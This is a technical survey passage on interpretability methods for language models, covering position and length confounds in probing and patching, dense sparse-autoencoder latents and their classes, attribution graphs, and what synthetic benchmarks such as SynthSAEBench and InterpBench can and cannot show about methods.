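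When the experimenter writes the inputs, randomization is better than any later correction for position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used lists of 20 statements about which object is in which box and shuffled the objects between prompts. An object's position in the list therefore could not help a probe identify the object, and a separate probe tested for position.

### Published cases and controls

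*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to recognize eight kinds of reasoning step, such as extracting facts from the question or stating the final answer. Many of these steps tend to occur at particular points in the trace. On Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only a step's position had an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.937 for the probe. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

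The same probe scored between 0.916 and 0.973 when tested separately within each fifth of the trace. Position therefore explains little of the probe's success, though steps within the same fifth still differ somewhat in position. Wording was a stronger alternative explanation, since a classifier given only the words of each step scored 0.849.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied single residual vectors from a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asked only for the answer. They then trained a probe to predict which vectors would make the model answer correctly. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by estimating each vector's position.

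To measure this, they shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. Each position kept its success rate, but nothing else in a vector could predict its label. A probe trained on the shuffled labels reached 0.552 on LLaMA 3.1 8B, compared with 0.836 for the probe trained on the original labels.

Another control gave every position one random label, so that a probe could succeed only by recognizing positions. The probe reached 0.615. This may understate how well the vectors encode position, because random labels change abruptly between neighbouring positions, and a linear probe can't easily follow such changes along a smooth curve. The shuffled labels are the better test, since they preserve the trend that a probe could exploit.

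Text length raises the same problem when a probe reads the last token. According to *LARFT* (2026), a probe can estimate response length from the last token's vector as early as layer 2. Length also predicts many labels of interest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often detect them as well as more sophisticated methods.

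In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether Qwen3-4B's code would pass its tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks. To control for prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each hidden-state dimension as a function of length and subtracted it, which lowered the AUROC to 0.842. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657.

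A linear correction removes only the linear relationship with length, so some length information probably remained. But none of Di Cicco's nonlinear models scored above 0.657 using length alone, so the remaining length information can't explain a score of 0.842. If longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, the correction may also have removed part of the model's representation of difficulty.

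Sometimes length hides a real difference between methods. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether sentence embeddings contain the number of separate propositions in a sentence. Token count alone correlated at 0.810 with the correct number, higher than two of the three probes. After controlling for length, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while those of rule-based measures fell to zero or below. On pairs of sentences of the same length, one established rule-based counter was correct only 41.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

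### Patching between inputs of different length

Activation patching usually assumes that each position in one prompt corresponds to the same position in the other. If each word is one token, patching position 3 of "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" replaces the vector for "Tower" with the vector for "is". Any change in the answer then reflects this mismatch as well as the change of monument.

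Matching tokens by their role fixes this but moves vectors between positions. The final "in" is at position 4 in one prompt and position 5 in the other. In GPT-2, copying its vector from position 4 to position 5 also copies the position signal for 4. Because the spiral is smooth, an error of one position is small, but an error of 50 could make a head attend to the wrong part of the text.

In a rotary model, the error depends on what the researcher copies. A head rotates its queries and keys after reading the residual stream, so a copied residual vector gets the correct rotation for its new position, but a key copied after rotation keeps the rotation for its old position. If that key moves from position 4 to position 5, the head computes attention from later tokens as if the key were one token farther away than it is.

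Many researchers avoid these problems by using templates in which both prompts have the same number of tokens. This narrows the test, often to names and words that are single tokens. Padding the start of the shorter prompt keeps more examples, but it shifts the position of every token in that prompt and may create a different attention sink. Researchers can also subtract the average activation at the old position from the copied vector and add the average at the new position, but this corrects only the average effect of position.

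Mehrafarin and Konstas copied vectors from anywhere in a reasoning text of up to 400 tokens to the last position of a short prompt. Only 17% of the patches gave a correct answer on LLaMA 3.1 8B. A failed patch could mean that the vector lacked the answer or that it didn't fit its new position. The position mismatch is probably a minor cause, because they patched only late layers, where few attention blocks remain that it could disrupt.

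### Position-driven units that look meaningful

Researchers often describe a neuron or SAE latent from the tokens on which it is most active. Suppose a neuron is active on the first ten tokens of every 1,000-token text, regardless of the words. If 90% of the occurrences of "Chapter" are among those tokens, the neuron is active on 90% of the occurrences of "Chapter" but only 1% of all tokens. Someone who reads the top examples would probably call it a neuron for chapter headings.

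To test that description, a researcher can put "Chapter" in the middle of a text and unrelated words at the start. A neuron for chapter headings should activate on "Chapter" in its new place, while a position neuron should still activate at the start. A sequence of random tokens is an even cleaner test because it has no typical opening words.

Comparing readings only with others from similar positions can also help, but it introduces an error of its own. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) measures how neurons respond to programming statements, such as loops, and standardizes each reading using reference values for its fifth of the prompt. Padding before a statement often pushed it into a later fifth, which changed the reference values. For eight statements whose readings were sensitive to length, keeping the original reference values reduced the measured sensitivity by a median of 26%,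 so about a quarter of the apparent effect had come from the standardization.

### Removing position that the model uses

Subtracting position averages from stored activations changes only the data a probe receives, but it can remove the signal being studied when position is part of the task. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes models that track how much of a sequence remains, for example when writing DNA sequences of the same length as earlier ones.

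If every sequence has 20 tokens, the number of tokens remaining is always 20 minus the position, so subtracting the average at each position erases this signal completely. If half the sequences have 20 tokens and half have 30, the numbers remaining at position 15 are 5 and 15. Subtracting their average of 10 leaves −5 and 5, which still distinguishes the two lengths. Varying sequence length is therefore a better way to preserve the signal than skipping the subtraction.

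Removing position signals inside a running model can also damage its behaviour. Wang tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by copying what followed the earlier occurrence. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. Wang measured how much lower the loss was on the second copy, and how much of this advantage disappeared after deleting two directions from the residual stream at every layer.

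For GPT-2, the deleted directions were the top two principal directions of the learned position vectors. For Pythia, Wang estimated position vectors by averaging the middle layer's activations over 32 random sequences that started with BOS. The last column gives the increase in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Induction advantage lost | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 31.3% | 0.4 |
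| GPT-2 Medium | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 32.1% | 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 87.9% | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 68.1% | 9.3 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the advantage. Induction in the larger GPT-2 models could still depend on position despite the small effects there, because the position signal occupies about 11 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and probably more than two in the others. Wang also chose two directions that many heads use and that carry much more position than token information. Deleting these removed 82% to 96% of the advantage in all six models. It also harmed much besides copying, since ordinary loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 in GPT-2 and by 8.1 to 9.7 in Pythia.

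The results for Pythia are harder to interpret because the estimated position vectors include the BOS token. If that token has massive activations, its average vector could dominate the estimate, and deleting the leading directions would remove those activations and the attention sinks that depend on them. Much of the damage might then come from losing these rather than from losing word order. Repeating the estimate without the first position would help separate the two effects.

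## Features that are active on many tokens

Position is relevant throughout a text, so a model that tracks it needs a signal that is active on every token. Trained SAEs usually contain some dense latents, which are active on more than about 10% of tokens and sometimes on half of them, even though SAEs are designed on the assumption that each feature is absent from most tokens. Researchers disagree about whether these latents represent something in the model or are a by-product of SAE training.

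### Why SAEs depend on sparsity

Sparsity helps SAE training find the features' directions. Suppose two features at right angles are each present on 1% of tokens. If the SAE's latents point along the features, an average of 0.02 of them are active per token. Latents turned by 45 degrees could reproduce the activations just as well, but two would be active for each feature present, raising the average to about 0.04. A sparsity penalty therefore favours latents that point along the features.

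If both signals are present on every token, two latents are active whichever way they point, so the penalty is the same and training can settle on any pair of axes in the plane. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports this pattern in real SAEs, where runs with different random seeds produced dense latents that differed individually but spanned the same subspace. A label for one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary mixture of signals.

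### Two latents for one direction

Many dense signals are also signed, meaning that they vary continuously between negative and positive values. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE often uses two of them for one such signal. Let the activation be $a = su$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ varies evenly between −3 and 3. Two latents with opposite directions reproduce it exactly:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-s), \qquad \hat{a} = f_1u + f_2(-u) = su$$

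When $s$ is 2, the latents are 2 and 0. When $s$ is −1.5, they are 0 and 1.5.

A single latent could replace the pair if the SAE's bias were $-3u$, because the latent would then equal $s+3$, which is never negative. But it would be active on practically every token, whereas both latents in the pair can be inactive when $s$ is near zero. If the SAE sets all values below 0.5 to zero, both are inactive on a sixth of tokens, and the reconstruction loses less than 0.5% of the variance. Each latent is then active on about 42% of tokens, so both count as dense.

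Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured how common such opposite, or antipodal, pairs are. With $e_i$ and $d_i$ as the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$, its antipodality score is

$$\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

In the example both cosines are −1, so the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the SAEs did not contain such duplicates. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The relationship between density and antipodality held for two SAE designs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

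### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training, in which case they should appear whatever the activations contain. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set the component of every activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the rest. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

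The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, both with 16,384 latents and with 32,768. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

Dense latents therefore come at least partly from the activations. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these directions. A large, meaningless fluctuation in the activations would also produce dense latents, and removing it would eliminate them. The control can't rule this out because it matched the number of latents but not the variance they account for. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of variance from other directions.

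Variance is unlikely to explain most dense latents, because Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, while the others lie mostly outside the top five components. The activations' mean may explain some of the rest. A large mean can keep a latent active on every token, and the workshop paper found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias.

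### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes. The table gives the test for each class.

| Class | Test | Where the latents occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 (ignoring sign) with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mainly before layer 10, text position throughout |
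| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes under steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the 10 directions to which the output matrix responds least | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the latent raises or lowers most share a first letter | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | AUROC above 0.75 when predicting the latent's activity from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
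| Principal-component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component | Usually one antipodal pair |

Position latents were found by projecting activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each latent's decoder direction, then comparing the ranking of these projections with the ranking of the distances. A correlation of 0.4 is modest, but the latents above it were clearly separated from the others. Inserting extra line breaks for formatting did not affect the paragraph latents, so these seem to follow real paragraph breaks. The test is correlational and doesn't show that later layers use the signal.

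Context-binding latents are active on long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject differs between documents. A pair of these latents in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues gave it texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had been active. They let the model continue each text normally, then steered it towards each latent by removing the pair's subspace and adding that latent's direction at twice its earlier strength. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more. When steering changed the judgement, it shifted towards the intended latent 76.5% of the time for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13, compared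 with about half if steering had no effect.

The judge also received phrases from other texts on which the same latents had been active. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. This is evidence against the latents having fixed, concrete meanings, because examples from any text should then have helped the judge reach a clear verdict. The meanings could still be fixed but very abstract, since a continuation about casinos would hardly resemble phrases about healthcare even if both shared some abstract property.

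The nullspace latents provide the clearest evidence that the model uses a dense direction. At layer 25, 0.4% of all latents pass the nullspace test, compared with 40% of dense latents. Sun and colleagues removed the information along individual latents' directions and measured the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than removing 50 random latents did. For one antipodal pair, removal lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank substantially when they froze the normalization layer's scale, so the pair appears to capture the same mechanism as confidence neurons. Other nullspace latents hardly affected entropy, and their function is unknown.

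Alphabet latents raise or lower the logits of many tokens that start with the same letter. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens start with R. Layer 25 had 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 were dense. Many of the others respond to a longer prefix, such as "br", and are active on well under 1% of tokens.

The meaningful-word class is less precise. Individual parts of speech predicted most latents poorly, and only the combined category reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for many of them. The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

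### Sparsity settings and dense latents

The argument that dense latents are artefacts starts from the training objective. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average number of active latents per token, known as L0, is $\sum_i p_i$. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on this sum. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents each active on 0.1%. TopK SAEs have the same weakness because they fix the sum at $k$. Neither design discourages a dense latent that improves reconstruction.

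Some settings make dense latents unavoidable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with up to 512 active latents per token, not far below the model's 768 dimensions. If such an SAE has 2,048 latents in total, the average latent must be active on 25% of tokens. At this setting, the latents also matched known properties such as sentiment less well than with a moderate number of active latents. This arithmetic doesn't explain dense latents in a typical modern SAE, such as one with 60 of 16,384 latents active per token, where the average latent is active on less than 0.4% of tokens.

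A less extreme setting can still produce bad latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compares SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 by projecting activations onto the latents' decoder directions. The projections should be near zero on most tokens if a direction matches one sparse feature, and widely spread if it mixes correlated features. The spread was wide at 10 and 2,000, much narrower at 200 and narrowest at 750, but at 750 a separate group of large values appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

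These SAEs apply one cutoff to all latents, so there may be no single setting that suits every feature. JumpReLU SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, learn a separate threshold for each latent. The mixing result makes it plausible that some dense latents are mixtures created by a poor setting, but the test did not measure density. Sun and colleagues found that changing L0 and the dictionary size did not remove the latents aligned with the first principal component or add many more. They studied the other classes at only one setting per layer.

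Dense features also appear under a different training objective. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs from their inputs instead of reconstructing activations. They found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to punctuation and grammar. The transcoder had 30 million features, so it had ample capacity to split the dense ones into more specific features.

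They found no antipodal pairs. The two features most nearly opposite in meaning were one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, and their cosine similarity was only −0.14. A transcoder's features describe an MLP's output, and opposite inputs to an MLP need not produce opposite outputs. Whether antipodal pairs appear therefore seems to depend on the method, but density does not seem to.

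### Penalizing frequent latents

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Their penalty has the form

$$\lambda\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term begins to dominate. The table shows the cost of the same total activity when it is divided in different ways, with $\lambda = 1$ and $p_0 = 0.1$.

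| Latents | Ordinary L0 penalty | With the frequency term |
|---|---|---|
| One active on 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Five active on 10% each | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 500 active on 0.1% each | 0.5 | 0.505 |

On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty eliminated most dense latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0 but compared well with TopK SAEs. The remaining latents were somewhat easier to interpret on average, when weighted by frequency.

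The table also shows a risk, because an SAE can cut the penalty on a dense latent by two thirds by splitting it into five latents that are no more meaningful. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are unsure whether dense latents should be removed at all. A reader's reply to *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* similarly objects that these latents may be the axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would move the SAE further from the model's own features.

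Google DeepMind trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with one penalty that holds L0 near a target and another that discourages frequently active latents (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the frequency penalty prevented dense latents from forming. The absence of dense latents in these SAEs therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 has no dense signals. The signals may be spread over many latents or left in the reconstruction error.

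The same SAEs use a version of the Matryoshka loss, which favours general features by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* recommends this design for frequent concepts such as parts of speech. In an ordinary SAE, latents for specific words often activate in place of a general latent, so the general latent is active less often than the feature it represents. The frequency penalty works against the Matryoshka loss by discouraging general latents that are active very often.

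An SAE could suppress dense latents whether or not they represent real signals, so the success of the penalty doesn't show where they come from. A better test would measure how well a penalized SAE reconstructs the dense subspace of an ordinary SAE, and how many latents it needs to do so. Interventions on the model itself provide even stronger evidence. The entropy experiment shows that the model uses at least one dense direction, and the steering experiments suggest the same for several more. Many of the unexplained latents could still be artefacts.

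### Descriptions and quality scores

Researchers often label latents automatically. A language model reads examples of text on which a latent is active and proposes a description, which another model then uses to predict the latent's activity on new text. Smith and colleagues found that scores from this procedure were lower for latents that were active more often, at every sparsity level they tried.

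Descriptions of context-binding latents can be specific but wrong. When Sun and colleagues asked for descriptions of one such latent using five examples from a single text, the answers included a particular book series and the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different texts, the answers became as vague as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Drawing examples from many texts prevents the wrongly specific descriptions but doesn't produce a useful one.

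An SAE's average score can be high even when its dense latents score poorly, because dense latents are few. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they number roughly 100 out of 16,384. Suppose they score 0.1 and all the others score 0.8. The plain average is then 0.80. If 20 of the 60 latents active on a typical token are dense, the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.57, which better reflects what a researcher would see when examining a token. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages. Weighting takes almost no extra work, but the result depends on the text used to measure the frequencies.

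Other scores make dense latents look too easy to explain. If a latent is active on 90% of tokens, the description "any token" covers every token where it is active and is right 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had this problem with their SAE of 2,048 latents because their score counted only whether a latent was active, not how strongly.

Frequency can also spoil comparisons between groups of latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts molecular structures, compared the most and least stable latents. It first matched the two groups by frequency as a control, but this put both in a range where almost no latent had a clear interpretation, so no difference could appear. The study then sampled less frequent latents in separate frequency bands.

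### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace how a model arrives at one output. In the method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), each node is a transcoder feature active at a particular position, and each edge measures one node's direct effect on another. For a 100-token prompt, a feature active on 0.1% of tokens adds an average of 0.1 nodes, while a feature active on 40% adds an average of 40, whatever the prompt is about.

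Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making attribution graphs, and note that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input. The library removes nodes with little influence, which makes the graph readable but doesn't separate dense features from the rest. A dense feature that contributes to every prediction can remain after pruning without helping to explain the prediction being studied.

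A researcher can reduce the clutter by tracing the difference between two candidate answers' logits, which the library supports. Any feature that raises both logits equally then has no effect on the difference. But the graph shows only why the model preferred one answer to the other, and leaves out whatever made both likely.

Some dense features seem to do nothing. The method freezes the normalization scale to make the edges exact, so a feature that regulates entropy through that scale, as some nullspace latents do, would have almost no direct effect on the output in the graph. Deleting it as unimportant would remove part of the model's computation.

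Another option is to give dense signals a separate path. McDougall and colleagues trained some transcoders with an extra matrix that maps an MLP's input directly to its output. A signed signal that the MLP passes on linearly can go through this matrix without using a pair of latents. But the matrix mixes all such signals together, so a researcher would still have to identify them.

### Frequent features in SynthSAEBench

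SynthSAEBench-16k includes features active on up to 40% of samples, but they are simpler than the dense signals in a language model. Their activations are never negative, and most of the features are clearly either on or off. An SAE can therefore represent each one with a single latent instead of an antipodal pair.

Even these features are hard for SAEs to recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used F1 to score how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest true feature. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so most of the information needed to detect those features was in the activations.

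Adding signed features to the generator would be easy, but the benchmark's scores would then penalize a correct solution. Suppose a signed feature is present on every sample and an antipodal pair of latents reproduces it perfectly. Each latent is active on only half of the samples, so its F1 is 0.67. The benchmark also scores the share of latents that match different features. This score ignores the sign of a direction, so it would count the second latent as a duplicate.

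## What passing or failing on a clean testbed shows

If SynthSAEBench had signed features, even a perfect SAE would score poorly. Misleading failures like this matter because researchers often defend clean testbeds as a minimum requirement. They argue that a method has little chance on a language model if it fails when its assumptions hold exactly and there is no nuisance structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test", and Gupta and colleagues make a similar claim for InterpBench.

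A method's failure on a clean testbed shows that it would also fail on a language model, but only if the testbed is at least as easy as the language model in every way that affects the method. Leaving out massive activations and attention sinks makes the task easier for most methods. But a testbed also has properties that language models lack, and if one of them causes the failure, the method may still work on a language model.

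### SAEs under ideal conditions

SynthSAEBench provides the best support for the argument. The best SAEs on the benchmark scored well below supervised probes (an F1 of 0.88 against 0.974), although the activations contained the information the SAEs needed. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on correct labels.

A common defence of SAEs, that language models may not represent every feature as a direction, can't explain their errors on SynthSAEBench, because every feature there is a direction by construction. Normalization, massive activations and attention sinks can't explain the errors either, because the data has none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the SAE designs and their training. One likely cause is that an SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features can reduce its squared error by using one latent for a mixture of features.

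The benchmark also reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have the latents that best match the features, although they reconstruct activations poorly.
- Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstruct activations best but have poor latents.
- SAE latents detect features less accurately than supervised probes.
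- Allowing more active latents per sample makes a latent miss fewer occurrences of its feature but raises more false alarms.
- Two leading designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, perform almost identically. (BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of in each sample.)

The first two patterns persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the features' correlations, frequencies, sizes and hierarchy. Nuisance structure is therefore not needed to produce any of the five patterns, though it could make them worse in a language model. The agreement is only qualitative, and all five patterns were known in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

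SynthSAEBench may also be harder than a language model in one respect. If $N$ features have random directions in $d$ dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

For SynthSAEBench this gives 0.16, close to the actual 0.15. (The paper's version of the formula omits the 2, but its numbers fit the formula with the 2 included.) The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of features. Even ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would have a typical similarity of only about 0.1. If a large model spreads its features as evenly as random directions, they overlap less than the benchmark's. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of overlap could then do better on the model.

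### Five circuit-finding methods on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main InterpBench models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, intervening on each connection between components and removing it if the intervention has little effect. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and an edgewise version learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to every connection at once, and EAP-IG is the gradient-averaging version described earlier.

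The score was AUROC, with the true circuit's connections as the positive examples. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The middle column is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model exceeds the other method's score on another randomly chosen model, counting ties as half.

| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
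| Subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference. EAP was clearly the worst. They report using an unpaired test, but their p-values match those of a paired one. For EAP against edgewise subnetwork probing, the p-value is 0.00003, or $2/2^{16}$, the lowest value a paired test on 16 models can give, so EAP seems to have done worse on every model.

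Failing a clean testbed should not disqualify a method from use on language models, since EAP fails one but does comparatively well on language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that attribution methods and methods that learn a mask were the best at finding circuits in the four language models of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes EAP and EAP-IG as the benchmark's two best attribution methods.

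Part of the InterpBench ranking does carry over, since EAP also scored below EAP-IG on the language models. But the two benchmarks measure different things. Nobody knows the true circuits of the language models, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness instead:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of two answers, and $N$ is the full model. $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its values on another input, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to those values. A circuit that fully preserves the logit difference scores 1. The benchmark computes this score for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and combines the results. A method can score well by finding connections that are sufficient for the answer, even if they are not the ones in a true circuit.

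### Gradients in perfectly trained networks

Gupta and colleagues inspected the InterpBench models and found very small gradients. They suggest that these gradients could explain EAP's poor scores and may result from training the models until they passed every intervention check.

The choice of output measure probably contributed. For the 14 classification tasks, EAP estimated changes in the cross-entropy loss. With two possible answers, if the correct one's logit is higher by $z$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient with respect to $z$ has size $1/(1+e^{z})$. The gradient is 0.12 at $z=2$ but only 0.000045 at $z=10$. If patching a connection lowers $z$ from 10 to −10, the loss rises by 10, but the gradient estimate is $20\times0.000045$, or about 0.0009.

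Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because dividing every connection's score by 10,000 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. The ranking can get worse only if the gradients shrink by different amounts, which can happen when EAP averages over inputs. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on one input and 99.99% on another, the first input's gradient is 100 times larger. A few inputs on which the model is less certain could then determine the ranking. EAP-IG is less vulnerable because it also measures gradients at points between the original and corrupted inputs, where the model is less confident.

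The gradient of a logit difference does not vanish in this way as the model becomes confident. Running EAP on InterpBench with logit difference as the measure would show how much of EAP's failure came from the loss function.

Gupta and colleagues' explanation of EAP's result undermines their claim that InterpBench is a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on it won't work on the best language models. Training a network to near certainty on every input can create a problem that is much milder in language models, because they are often uncertain about the next token.

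### What the realism checks measure

The evidence that InterpBench models are realistic comes from two comparisons with ordinarily trained transformers. The first compares weight histograms, and the strictly trained model's histogram was much closer to the ordinary model's than the compiled model's was. A histogram shows how common each weight value is but not where the weights are, so shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would destroy the circuit without changing the histogram.

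The second comparison measures behaviour under ablation. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at different thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded the network's accuracy. The accuracies of strictly trained models correlated at 0.80 with those of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. Models from the older, less strict training had a correlation of 0.86, even though components outside their intended circuits affected their answers. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to interpret. Still, a high correlation does not guarantee that a model's annotations are correct.

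In both comparisons, the ordinary models are tiny transformers trained on the same algorithmic tasks. Neither comparison measures how closely InterpBench resembles a language model, and neither covers vector lengths, offsets or attention sinks.

The true circuits in InterpBench can also fail the kind of test researchers use on language models. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the true circuit with averages, the 14 classification models had accuracies between 63% and 100%. The model that counts "x" tokens had no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value, although 84% were within 0.25. Its training had intervened on one component outside the circuit at a time, so small changes could add up when all of them were replaced together. A method that found this circuit perfectly would have an AUROC of 1, but the circuit could still look unfaithful.

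InterpBench circuits are also much more concentrated than the circuit researchers found in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification. In InterpBench's model for that task, replacing the output of the median circuit component changed 99% of the answers. In GPT-2 Small, replacing a circuit component changed 2.8% of the answers on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside the circuit. (These averages leave out the first MLP, which changed nearly every answer but has no clear place in the published circuit.) Passing on InterpBench therefore shows that a method can distinguish very large effects from almost none, which is easier than finding the weak, widely distributed effects in GPT-2 Small.

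### Checking SAE scores against known features

A testbed can also check the scores that researchers use to judge methods. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench-16k to test three scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to see whether they capture a concept.
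- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class and checks whether this harms the probe for that class more than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that relies partly on a misleading cue, and checks whether removing the latents linked to the cue makes the probe less biased.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data, recreated the three tests there, and compared the SAEs' scores on each test with how closely their decoder directions matched the true features. The table gives the rank correlations on features that the SAEs had room to learn. The range for sparse probing covers three kinds of task, one of which also involves rarer features.

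| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 (standard setting) | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 (standard setting) | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR at the standard setting. The minimum-requirement argument is convincing here because the perfect SAE rules out the testbed being too hard as an explanation.

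Results on Gemma-2-2B support the same conclusion. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

Sparse probing did best on the synthetic test but has weaknesses. On tasks about single features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between their directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also does not use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, the score changed only from 0.858 to 0.857.

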